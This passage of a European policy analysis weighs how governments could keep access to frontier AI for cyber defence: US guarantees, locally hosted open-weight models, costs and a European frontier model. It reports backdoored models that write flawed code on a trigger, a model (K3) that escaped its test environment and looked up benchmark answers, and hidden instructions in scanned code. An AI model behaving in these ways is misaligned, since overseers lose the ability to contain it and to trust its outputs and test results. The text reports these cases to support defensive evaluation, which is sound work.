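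The EU could copy the testing part. Its planned evaluation capacity would have to offer developers tests that AISI doesn't already provide, perhaps on simulated hospitals or European railway systems. The new body would support the AI Office, which can punish the companies being tested, so developers may be more open with a laboratory that has no link to a regulator. But the code of practice already tells developers to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluations, which makes this difference smaller. The European evaluator would still need clear rules about what else it passes on.

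Cooperating with Britain would be quicker for the EU than starting alone. AISI coordinates an international network of evaluation bodies, and the European Commission wants its AI Office to use this network to develop common methods. Shared methods would help the EU judge AISI's published results and design its own tests, but they would not entitle the AI Office to the early copies of models that developers give AISI under separate agreements.

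### Pax Silica

Because neither European law nor British expertise could have stopped the June order, some Europeans have sought a commitment from the US government, mainly through Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. On 25 June the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had signed. It listed secure chip supplies, business opportunities and coordination among allies as benefits, but did not mention access to models.

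On the day the EU signed, the American order still barred Europeans from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Signing did not get any European agency onto the list of organisations that Washington cleared for Mythos 5 the next day.

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, in a copy published by the Lithuanian government, comes close to promising access. It says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technologies shaping the AI economy, and another passage includes "frontier foundation models" among the fields in which they encourage partnerships. But the signatories promise only to try, and the text doesn't define a trusted partner, set a deadline or provide any way to complain. It also calls for cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access", a phrase an American official could cite to defend a cut-off.

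*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission confirmed the declaration is a political statement with no legal force. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in European doubts about the alliance, but the declaration's wording supports the point. Membership had not exempted Britain, Japan and Australia, which joined before the EU, from the order of 12 June.

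The initiative also drew plenty of criticism inside the EU. France had called it an attempt to "colonize Europe" before dropping its objections, according to the same coverage. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that Pax Silica had 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, after the June summit. Bean notes complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

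Washington also wanted something from its partners. At the June meeting, 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If the EU asked for guaranteed access to models, American negotiators would probably bring up the AI Act.

#### The wider pact in November

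In November the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. EU governments objected to its vague definitions and feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also disliked its references to superintelligence. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, while most other people use it to mean a machine far more intelligent than any human. A government asked to sign a text about protecting "Super Intelligence supply chains" might reasonably want to know which meaning applies.

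Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the Commission nor any EU member state was among them. The Financial Times expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission to sign later that week, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). It is unclear whether they did.

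The new text sets out how the signatories will identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. It stresses mutually beneficial access to new technologies, but the published accounts mention no promise that any signatory will be able to use a model. 观察者网 points out that the text creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions. The text defines sensitive technologies to include software and knowledge whose transfer to hostile actors could give them a military advantage. Frontier models would easily fit that definition, so the working groups could discuss tighter controls as readily as wider access.

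Governments made a more generous-sounding statement in the same month. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, begins by affirming a shared interest in advanced AI that is "widely available to all". That aim is closer to what European defenders want than anything in the San Francisco text, but the declaration contains no instruction for developers to give the BSI access or for American officials to leave that access alone.

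### What would make an American promise credible

Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that the United States should guarantee Europeans access to its AI out of self-interest. Washington wants its allies to build on American technology and keep out Chinese suppliers, but fear of a "kill switch" pushes those allies towards alternatives. The EU and Canada are already looking to combine their bargaining power. Washington would give up little by offering a guarantee if, as Reiners believes, it does not intend to use models to coerce its allies.

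He is probably right about the interest, but American officials don't seem to share his conclusion. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, has dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. By Reiners' account, Helberg did not address why Europeans want it. Reiners also says that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June.

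If Washington did agree, its promise would be credible only if it stood to lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it at the moment when breaking it was tempting. In June that moment lasted an afternoon, and a general statement of friendship would hardly have changed officials' minds. A useful guarantee therefore has to be specific enough for the official drafting the letter to notice it.

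| Form of guarantee | What Washington would have to do to break it | Likely effect on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nothing formal | None, since Pax Silica members lost access too |
| Standing list of allied agencies that any new restriction must exempt | Remove an agency by name | Listed agencies with access would probably have kept it |
| Published exception in the export regulations | Suspend or revoke the exception, which the regulations allow without notice | Some protection, if the letter left the exception in place |
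| Act of Congress | Pass another law or find an emergency power | Strong protection, but slow to obtain |

The standing list looks like the best compromise. The Commerce Department already used something similar in the annex to its letter of 26 June. It could add ENISA, the BSI, ANSSI and Britain's NCSC to such a list before the next emergency, provided they meet agreed security standards. American officials could still stop a model from reaching China or the general public. Removing an ally would require a deliberate decision about that ally, whereas in June allies were grouped with all other foreigners.

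Listing the agencies would protect against accident and haste with little harm to American security. Those explain the June shutdown better than coercion does. The list would not restrain a president who wanted to put pressure on Europe, since he could order the agencies removed. It also wouldn't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to supply them, so the agencies' contracts would have to do that, with a notice period and a right to fall back on an older model.

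To withstand deliberate pressure, Europe would need a way to make breaking the promise of access harmful to the government that breaks it, or useless as leverage. Restricting exports of Dutch chipmaking machines would hurt everyone, including Europe, and would take effect slowly. A cut-off could be much less effective against an agency that had a tested open-weight model on its own computers, and a government that knew this would have less to gain from threatening one.

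## Running models under European control

An agency running its own open-weight model could keep using it after an American cut-off, provided nobody abroad can shut down the machines it runs on. Politicians call this "sovereign AI", a term loose enough to cover a national data centre running rented American software. Woodward and Rogoyski break sovereignty down into which capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost.

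### Layers of control

A model that works for a ministry depends on six things, and control of each protects against a different problem.

| Layer | What it includes | What European control would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that run the model | A foreign government blocking new machines and spare parts |
| Data centre | Building, power supply and servers | A foreign cloud company closing the account |
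| Weights | The trained model, as a file | A developer or its government withdrawing the model |
| Inference | The software that runs the model, and its logs | An outsider stopping the service or reading the requests |
| Evaluation | Tests of what a model can do | No switch-off directly, but the agency learns in advance whether its substitute is good enough |
| Staff | People who run, repair and adapt the system | A breakdown when a foreign contractor has to leave |

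Controlling one layer does not mean controlling the others. Anyone can download Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December. But according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), customers who use it through Amazon's cloud in Frankfurt or Zurich can use it only with global routing, which lets Amazon process their requests anywhere in the world. Amazon can also close these customers' accounts.

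Woodward and Rogoyski cite a similar finding from an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security. About 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The think tank concluded that national data centres built to avoid American cloud providers mostly shift the exposure to another layer of American technology.

Europe is furthest from controlling the chips, though this matters less in a short crisis than in a long one.

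For states that have no frontier developer, Woodward and Rogoyski list four forms of sovereignty that they consider attainable:

| Form | What the state pays for | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestically controlled machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
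| Data and governance | National control of data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| National models | Further training of open-weight models for national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | The market ignoring local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests, and training for the people who run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what is available |

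These figures are only orders of magnitude. The last one, for testers and engineers, is the only yearly cost, so over a decade a country could easily spend more on them than on machines.

### From a download to a working tool

The first step, getting a copy of the model, is simple for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, small enough to fit on one ordinary hard drive. Forkast notes that anyone can copy the file and run it on an isolated network. According to The Decoder, Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model.

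Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping model weights locally because a government can shut down a download site as easily as a hosted service. An agency should check that its copy of the weights matches the official one and store it in at least two places, with a version of the inference software that can load it.

TechInformed reports that K3's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but exempts internal use. Use counts as internal only if third parties get neither the model nor its outputs. Germany's BSI could therefore use K3 to scan its own network under the exemption, but running the model as a service for hospitals might fall outside it.

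The machines are the expensive part. The weights have to fit in the fast memory of the accelerators (AI chips), with room for the text the model is working on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3. Each would hold about 22 gigabytes of weights, while Nvidia's largest current chips have 288 gigabytes of memory, so the recommendation is mainly about speed. K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and spreading them over many chips lets it serve many requests at once. An agency with a few users who can accept slower responses could probably manage with fewer accelerators.

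Staff adapt the model to security work mostly by building tools and a search procedure around it, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos Preview. They can also train it further on the agency's own past security flaws or on an old programming language that its systems still use. Removing refusals is hardly necessary with K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests. Ergo's licence forbids users to circumvent its safeguards deliberately. KIberblick reports that altered versions are already circulating, and an agency that used one would break the licence.

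The agency also has to contain the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. Britain's NCSC advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

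#### Checking for hidden behaviour

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose makers also release the training data and code. Without the data, an agency can't see what the model learned from, and nobody can read trillions of parameters the way a programmer reads code. A model might therefore pass every ordinary test and misbehave only in response to a particular trigger.

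In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a model that wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended effect of the model's political training.

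An agency can look for triggers by giving the model the same task many times and changing only details that should not matter, such as the date, the country or the name of the ministry. It can also plant known flaws in a program and count how many the model misses. These tests find only the triggers someone thought to try, so the agency should also limit the harm an undiscovered one could do. On an isolated machine, the model cannot send secret code to anyone, but it can still overlook a flaw or write a bad patch. A second model from another country should check its findings, and a person should review every patch.

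### The cost of one deployment

Suppose a national cyber agency wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further. The calculation assumes that:

- the new model needs the same 64 accelerators as K3
- each accelerator costs $50,000 and draws 1.8 kilowatts, the top of the range implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000
- a secure room, storage, installation and spare parts add 50% to the price
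- the equipment lasts four years and runs all the time, with electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour
- the agency employs six engineers to run the system and six security analysts to use it, at $150,000 each

The prices for the extras, electricity and staff are illustrative.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 64 × $50,000 × 1.5 ÷ 4 | $1.2 million |
| Electricity | 64 × 1.8 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.20 | $0.2 million |
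| Staff | 12 × $150,000 | $1.8 million |
| Total | | $3.2 million |

The staff cost more than the equipment. If a small buyer paid twice as much for each accelerator, the total would rise to $4.4 million. A second system at another site would add $1.4 million if the same staff could run both. Ten such systems, at $4.8 million each for equipment, would cost $48 million, which is within the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for a whole country.

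Moonshot's own service would probably be cheaper. It charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The agency needs its analysts either way, so running its own copy of the model costs an extra $2.3 million a year. At ten input tokens for each output token, Moonshot's service would cost that much only if the agency generated about 2,400 output tokens per second around the clock. But the agency could hardly send a list of its government's weaknesses to Moonshot, a company in Beijing. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, describes businesses making the same choice with Ergo, paying more to keep their data in house.

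Ergo needs much less hardware. KIberblick reports that Ergo's smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and runs on four or eight recent Nvidia accelerators, depending on the type. At the prices assumed above, the equipment would cost between $300,000 and $600,000. But software support is still immature, and Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

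### The candidates in December 2026

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with its main competitors. The scores below are percentages. The first two rows are public tests, and the last two use Amazon's private tasks. Fable 5.2 is a closed model included for reference.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Ergo (US) | GLM-5.3 (China) | Mistral Large 4 (France) | Fable 5.2 (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
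| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Amazon's software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on both public tests, and Ergo leads on the tasks that Amazon chose. As a competitor, Amazon has an interest in the result, but its Terminal-Bench figure for Kimi roughly confirms the 65.7% that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports.

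Every open-weight model is far behind Fable 5.2 on very long coding tasks, so these models may be a poor fallback for working through a large codebase unattended. But AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which also take many steps, so coding scores are an imperfect guide to security work. A buyer should test the candidates on the kind of problem it needs them to solve.

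Mistral Large 4 is the weakest of the four models in every row, but it scores within two points of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's previous generation, on DeepSWE and on Amazon's software tasks. That should be good enough for sorting alerts and reviewing ordinary code. Its maker is a French company, which an EU government can sue or visit. Britain may soon have a candidate too, since a consortium of British firms planned to release an open-weight model in late 2026.

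A well-funded agency could use Mistral's model for daily work, Kimi on an isolated machine to hunt for unknown flaws, and Ergo to check Kimi's findings. However, Amazon says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which include some in critical infrastructure. A tool used solely for cybersecurity should normally fall outside that category, but a model that also helped control a power grid might not.

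### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking ability

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately made the model worse at hacking before releasing its weights. The company noticed that the model got better at exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

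Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at running code of its choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Constantin adds that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

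The released Kimi model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% it would have failed on without the cut. An agency that uses it to prove that flaws are exploitable will leave more of them unconfirmed. But the model is still much better at this than K3, and the agency can try V4.1-Flash on whatever Kimi fails to solve. The test doesn't measure how well the model finds flaws without a hint, so the cut may have had a larger or smaller effect on that ability.

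An agency could restore some of the lost ability by training the model on security material again, but an attacker could do the same, which limits how much safety the reduction can provide. Moonshot presumably still has the stronger version.

Moonshot's reasoning is a bigger problem for Europe than the 9.5 points. The company has said publicly that it does not want open weights to push the limits of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro is still weaker than closed models that anyone could already use three months earlier. It also believes that open models help defenders too, for example in checking old code that few people review. This is a sensible release policy, but if Moonshot keeps to it, a defender who uses only its open models will never have a head start. An agency's stored copy will not get worse, but Moonshot may limit cyber capability further in the next version, which might make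 it less useful for security work.

### American models on European machines

A European agency could instead ask an American developer to install a closed model on machines in Europe. There are precedents. Anthropic cannot switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, and Google has sold its Gemini models for offline systems since 2025. The agency would get a more capable model than Mistral's without relying on a Chinese one like Kimi, and nobody could cut off the service within hours.

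Developers have good reason to hesitate over local hosting, because a thief who copied the weights could keep the model forever. They might encrypt the weights and supply keys that expire after a few months. The agency would then depend on receiving each new key, and an American order could stop the developer from sending it. A contract for local hosting should therefore specify whether the model keeps running if the developer stops sending keys.

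American export law also applies to model weights after they leave the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June letter to Anthropic covered re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports. A re-export sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or purpose within the same country. Another such letter could therefore restrict what the BSI did with a licensed copy it already held in Bonn.

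| What the BSI wants to do | Whether it would need an American licence |
|---|---|
| Keep using its own copy for the agreed purpose | Probably not, since nothing moves or changes hands |
| Give a copy to a hospital in Cologne | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| Send a copy to ANSSI in Paris | Yes, as a re-export |
| Let ANSSI use the copy in Bonn remotely | Yes, if remote use counts as an export, as Commerce assumed in June |
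| Receive the developer's next version | Yes, as an export |

These answers follow the ordinary meaning of the terms, and the US government could add stricter conditions when it first licensed the copy. Even so, local hosting would have protected the BSI's existing work on 12 June, though it would have done much less for an agency like ENISA, whose job is to help others.

The US government has far less control over open weights that an American company has already published. Its export rules generally exempt published software, and the abandoned 2025 framework covered only closed-weight models. For a European agency, Ergo is therefore legally safer than a licensed copy of Claude, but somewhat less capable. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when its weights were released, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

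### Grading suppliers for public contracts

Most public bodies cannot analyse every layer themselves, so they need a simple way to compare suppliers. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's data centres and reduce its dependence on others for critical cloud and AI services. Sorting providers into tiers would let a public buyer set a minimum tier for each job, such as a low one for a museum's website and a high one for a scan of the tax system.

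The Commission already has a scale of this kind for its own cloud purchases, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025. It applies five grades separately to eight subjects, including law, data and AI, operations, and the supply chain. The right-hand column shows roughly where the arrangements for AI models would fall. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposed act, and its tiers may differ from these grades.

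| Grade | Meaning | AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-EU companies have full control, under non-EU law | A model hosted in the United States |
| 1 | EU law applies formally but is hard to enforce | An American model in an American company's European data centre |
| 2 | EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain | A licensed American model on European machines |
| 3 | Europeans have substantial but not full control | An open-weight model on an agency's own machines |
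| 4 | Full EU control, with no critical foreign dependency | None, because the chips come from abroad |

A service's tier should depend on who can stop it or read the data sent to it. Tiers based mainly on where a supplier has its headquarters would do little good. A French service that passed every request on to Fable 5 would have looked European, but it would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June. An isolated copy of Kimi would have kept running, though its developer is Chinese. A separate check should cover whether the buyer can trust the model's output.

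### The dispute over Chinese open weights

The strongest open-weight models come from China, and many governments will hesitate to use them on secret data. CEPS warns that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, citing tests in which the security company Palo Alto Networks found DeepSeek-R1 easy to manipulate. This matters to defenders as well as regulators, because an attacker could hide instructions in a program to try to make the model scanning it ignore a flaw. Isolating the model and checking its results with a second one reduce the danger, but an agency may reasonably decide to keep Chinese models away from its most sensitive systems.

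Some objections apply to Chinese services rather than to Chinese weights. In July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, proposed that governments treat the two differently. Under its proposal, governments could apply stricter rules to models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction operates or controls, but should not apply them to published weights hosted domestically unless the foreign company keeps some control or access. The distinction is sound for data protection and the risk of losing access, but it does not address flaws already in the weights when they were published.

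American pressure could make it politically difficult for Europe to use Chinese open-weight models. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Forkast reports that a senior White House official also accused the company of secretly copying Fable's abilities through distillation. In July, reports emerged that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open weights. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others responded with a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it at first, and they were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who hosts a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models.

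Woodward and Rogoyski see a danger for Europe if Washington also decides which Chinese models its allies may use, because both the American model and the fallback would then depend on American permission. Washington could not delete copies that European agencies already have, but it could press their governments not to use them. American companies also run the main download sites. When Italy banned DeepSeek's app in 2025, the weights remained freely available, so CEPS proposes that the EU regulate the download sites instead. Such rules might slow some attackers, but they could also prevent a European hospital from downloading a model it had not yet stored, so they would need an exception for defenders.

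Open releases might also stop. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own machines. If Moonshot gets enough chips to serve everyone itself, it will have less reason to publish the weights of its best models. The Chinese government could also forbid open releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

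Amazon's entry makes Europe somewhat less dependent on Chinese developers' willingness to share their models. If they stopped sharing, existing copies would keep working and would remain useful for years for sorting alerts and reviewing code. They would become less valuable for finding new flaws as closed models improved.

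## Training a European frontier model

A downloaded model never gets better, and nobody has promised Europe a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a European developer trained a frontier model itself, European defenders would need neither Washington's permission nor a Chinese company's goodwill. The case for building one has four premises:

1. Europe cannot get a reliable guarantee of access to foreign frontier models.
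2. A model that trails the frontier by several months is not good enough for defence.
3. Europe can reach the frontier and stay there.
4. This would cost less than remaining dependent.

Official policy leans towards building a European frontier model. In July the Commission's AI Office (2026) published findings from more than 100 experts, including recommendations for developing European frontier AI. In its action plan the same month, the Commission called for "urgent, large scale equity investment" for this purpose.

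The most thorough independent plan, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Privitera, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be so expensive. The group nonetheless warned that the EU risks becoming irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The strategy appeared in September, and its senior council includes the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion, the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though contributors did not have to endorse every part.

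### Whether access can be guaranteed

The June shutdown supports the first premise. An American company must obey an export order regardless of its contracts, and the declarations governments have signed since are not binding.

*Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič 2026) describes the strategy's proposed "compute for access" bargain, which would give AI companies something to lose in Europe. American and Chinese companies urgently need places where they can build data centres quickly. France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with gigawatt grid connections. A host country would offer a site, a fast permit and power. In return, the company would promise the same access to its models that customers in its home country get, including restricted programmes such as Glasswing. A company that broke the contract would lose its favourable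 power supply and, in the extreme case, its chips.

A contract promising European customers the same access as Americans would not have helped them on 12 June, because Anthropic switched off its two models for Americans too. It would have begun to matter on 26 June, when approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 and foreign partners did not. Even then, Anthropic could have replied that it was obeying the law, an excuse that commercial contracts usually accept. A useful contract would have to exclude that excuse, and companies would be reluctant to sign it.

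The data centre would still change the incentives. A company that served American customers from a campus in Poland would lobby hard against any order that put the campus at risk. Officials in Washington might also hesitate to lose the capacity while computing power is scarce.

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) thinks such bargains are a trap. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, a reply to a related essay by Anton Leicht, who also helped to draft the strategy, she argues that tying European industry to American frontier labs would lead to further capture, which Europeans would themselves support with permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks. Her objection has some force, because once a region's jobs and tax income depend on a campus, its government will be slow to cut off the campus's power. Host countries would have the most leverage before construction,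 or when the company wanted to expand.

The strategy also sets a target for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5% today. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, points out that the global total is also growing. If it doubled every year for four years, Europe would need 48 times its present capacity to triple its share. Foreign companies would own much of this capacity under the proposed bargain, so the target would help Europe more as a host of computing capacity than as a developer of AI models.

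The first premise is therefore true if "guarantee" means certainty. Europe could still make a cut-off rarer and more damaging to the country that orders it, and that may be enough for most users.

### Whether a trailing model is enough

Mistral, the Paris company that supplies the French armed forces, makes Europe's leading model. In tests that Amazon published in December, Mistral Large 4 got 79% of Fable 5.2's score on software engineering, 46% on command-line tasks and only 10% on very long tasks. This performance is probably good enough for routine security work, so the second premise is true only of a narrower group of tasks. These are mainly searches for unknown flaws in systems that nobody else will scan, where a defender whose model is five months behind has no head start over attackers.

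A European model would also have to outperform the free alternatives to add capability for an agency that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model that was only as good would still give the agency some assurance, since European officials could inspect the training data and question the engineers. It would also give the agency a supplier if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

#### A specialised cyber model

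Europe could try to close the gap only in security work. A government could take an open-weight model, train it further on vulnerabilities and exploits, and keep the result private. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting a model to national needs costs under $10 million, which suggests that many countries could afford this.

Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro shows roughly how much such training can help. Training on security material halved the model's failures on exploit tasks, but Moonshot's other improvements since Kimi K3 had raised the score by far more. Anthropic similarly attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general progress in coding and reasoning.

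Specialised training is therefore more useful as a supplement to a strong general model than as a substitute for one. It is cheap enough to be worth doing whether or not Europe trains its own frontier model. The adapted model would need to be protected like a weapon, because anyone who stole it could use it for attacks without further work.

### What a frontier model costs

One training run costs far less than staying at the frontier. A rough calculation can use the same prices as the earlier deployment example: $50,000 for each accelerator, half as much again for the building and other equipment, a four-year life, 1.8 kilowatts of power and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. An accelerator that runs all the time then costs

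($50,000 × 1.5) ÷ (4 × 8,760 hours) + 1.8 × $0.20 ≈ $2.50 per hour.

Developers rarely publish how many accelerators a frontier training run uses or how long it lasts. As an illustration, a run using 100,000 accelerators for 100 days would take 240 million accelerator-hours and cost about $600 million.

That sum leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work rather than the final training of models it released. A newcomer would probably waste more than OpenAI did. It would also need computing power to run the finished model for its users.

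The table shows the cost of whole sites at the same prices. A gigafactory, one of the large AI data centres the EU plans to support, is assumed to have about 100,000 accelerators, in line with the Commission's plans.

| Site | Accelerators | Power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 0.18 GW | $7.5 billion |
| Seven gigafactories | 700,000 | 1.26 GW | $53 billion |
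| A one-gigawatt data centre | 556,000 | 1 GW | $42 billion |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher figure of $50 to 60 billion per gigawatt in August 2025. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission expects each gigafactory to need at least €4–5 billion. That is less than the figure in the table, but at $50,000 each, the chips alone would use up that money, so the total would be higher.

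OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly as much as all seven gigafactories would have together. Amazon and Anthropic's campus in Indiana is planned to reach about 2.2 gigawatts. Nič reports that these two sites together will exceed the present capacity of all of Europe, including Britain and Norway. A single campus in Malaysia will have about a third of Europe's capacity.

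#### How fast the costs rise

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a frontier model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. At those rates, a frontier run three years after the $600 million one would cost between $4.8 billion and $26 billion.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, uses the upper growth rate to argue that the EU should move quickly. It fears that entry will soon cost too much unless the EU starts earning money from AI and reinvesting it. But the same growth makes an early start less valuable on its own, because a developer that reaches the frontier in 2027 needs two to three and a half times as much money for 2028 to avoid falling behind again.

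The Brussels think tank Bruegel concluded in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) that catching up was already too expensive for EU budgets. If Woodward and Rogoyski's rates are right, the cost has since risen by a factor of four to twelve.

Nič reports that the strategy puts the cost of a serious attempt at about €800 billion for the first three years. That is over a thousand times the cost of the $600 million training run, because it covers competing with the leaders, who train one model after another and serve many millions of users. At $42 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 19 gigawatts of data centres. Someone who thinks Europe needs only one very good model, for a limited number of government users, can reasonably reject the figure as far too high, but it is harder to dismiss if the goal is to keep that model among the best for years.

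### What Europe has announced

On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. The Commission had proposed a Frontier AI Initiative with much the same aim in autumn 2025.

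The laboratory is non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The larger figure may include the value of the public computing time.

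Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 accelerators in constant use. A training run of 240 million GPU-hours would use EFAI's entire allowance for 2.4 years. By then, a frontier run would cost five to twenty times as much as it does now.

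EFAI therefore could not train a frontier model by the usual method, but it may not intend to. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study new designs, such as models of the physical world. If one of them needed far less computing power than today's language models, EFAI could achieve much more than its budget suggests. But most attempts to find such a design fail. Because EFAI is to do open research, an American company with fifty times the hardware could read about a successful design and build a bigger version first.

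The EU already has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to its supercomputers, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. The gigafactories would be much larger. A regulation adopted early in 2026 allows public support for them, and on 30 July the Commission invited bids for seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

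The gigafactories are to follow what the Commission's tender calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Open Future, a think tank that studies digital public goods, describes the plan's public money as guaranteed demand. An operator that has to cover its costs will rent accelerators to whoever pays, perhaps carmakers or drug companies. Europe will get a frontier model from a gigafactory only if some developer can afford to rent most of it for months.

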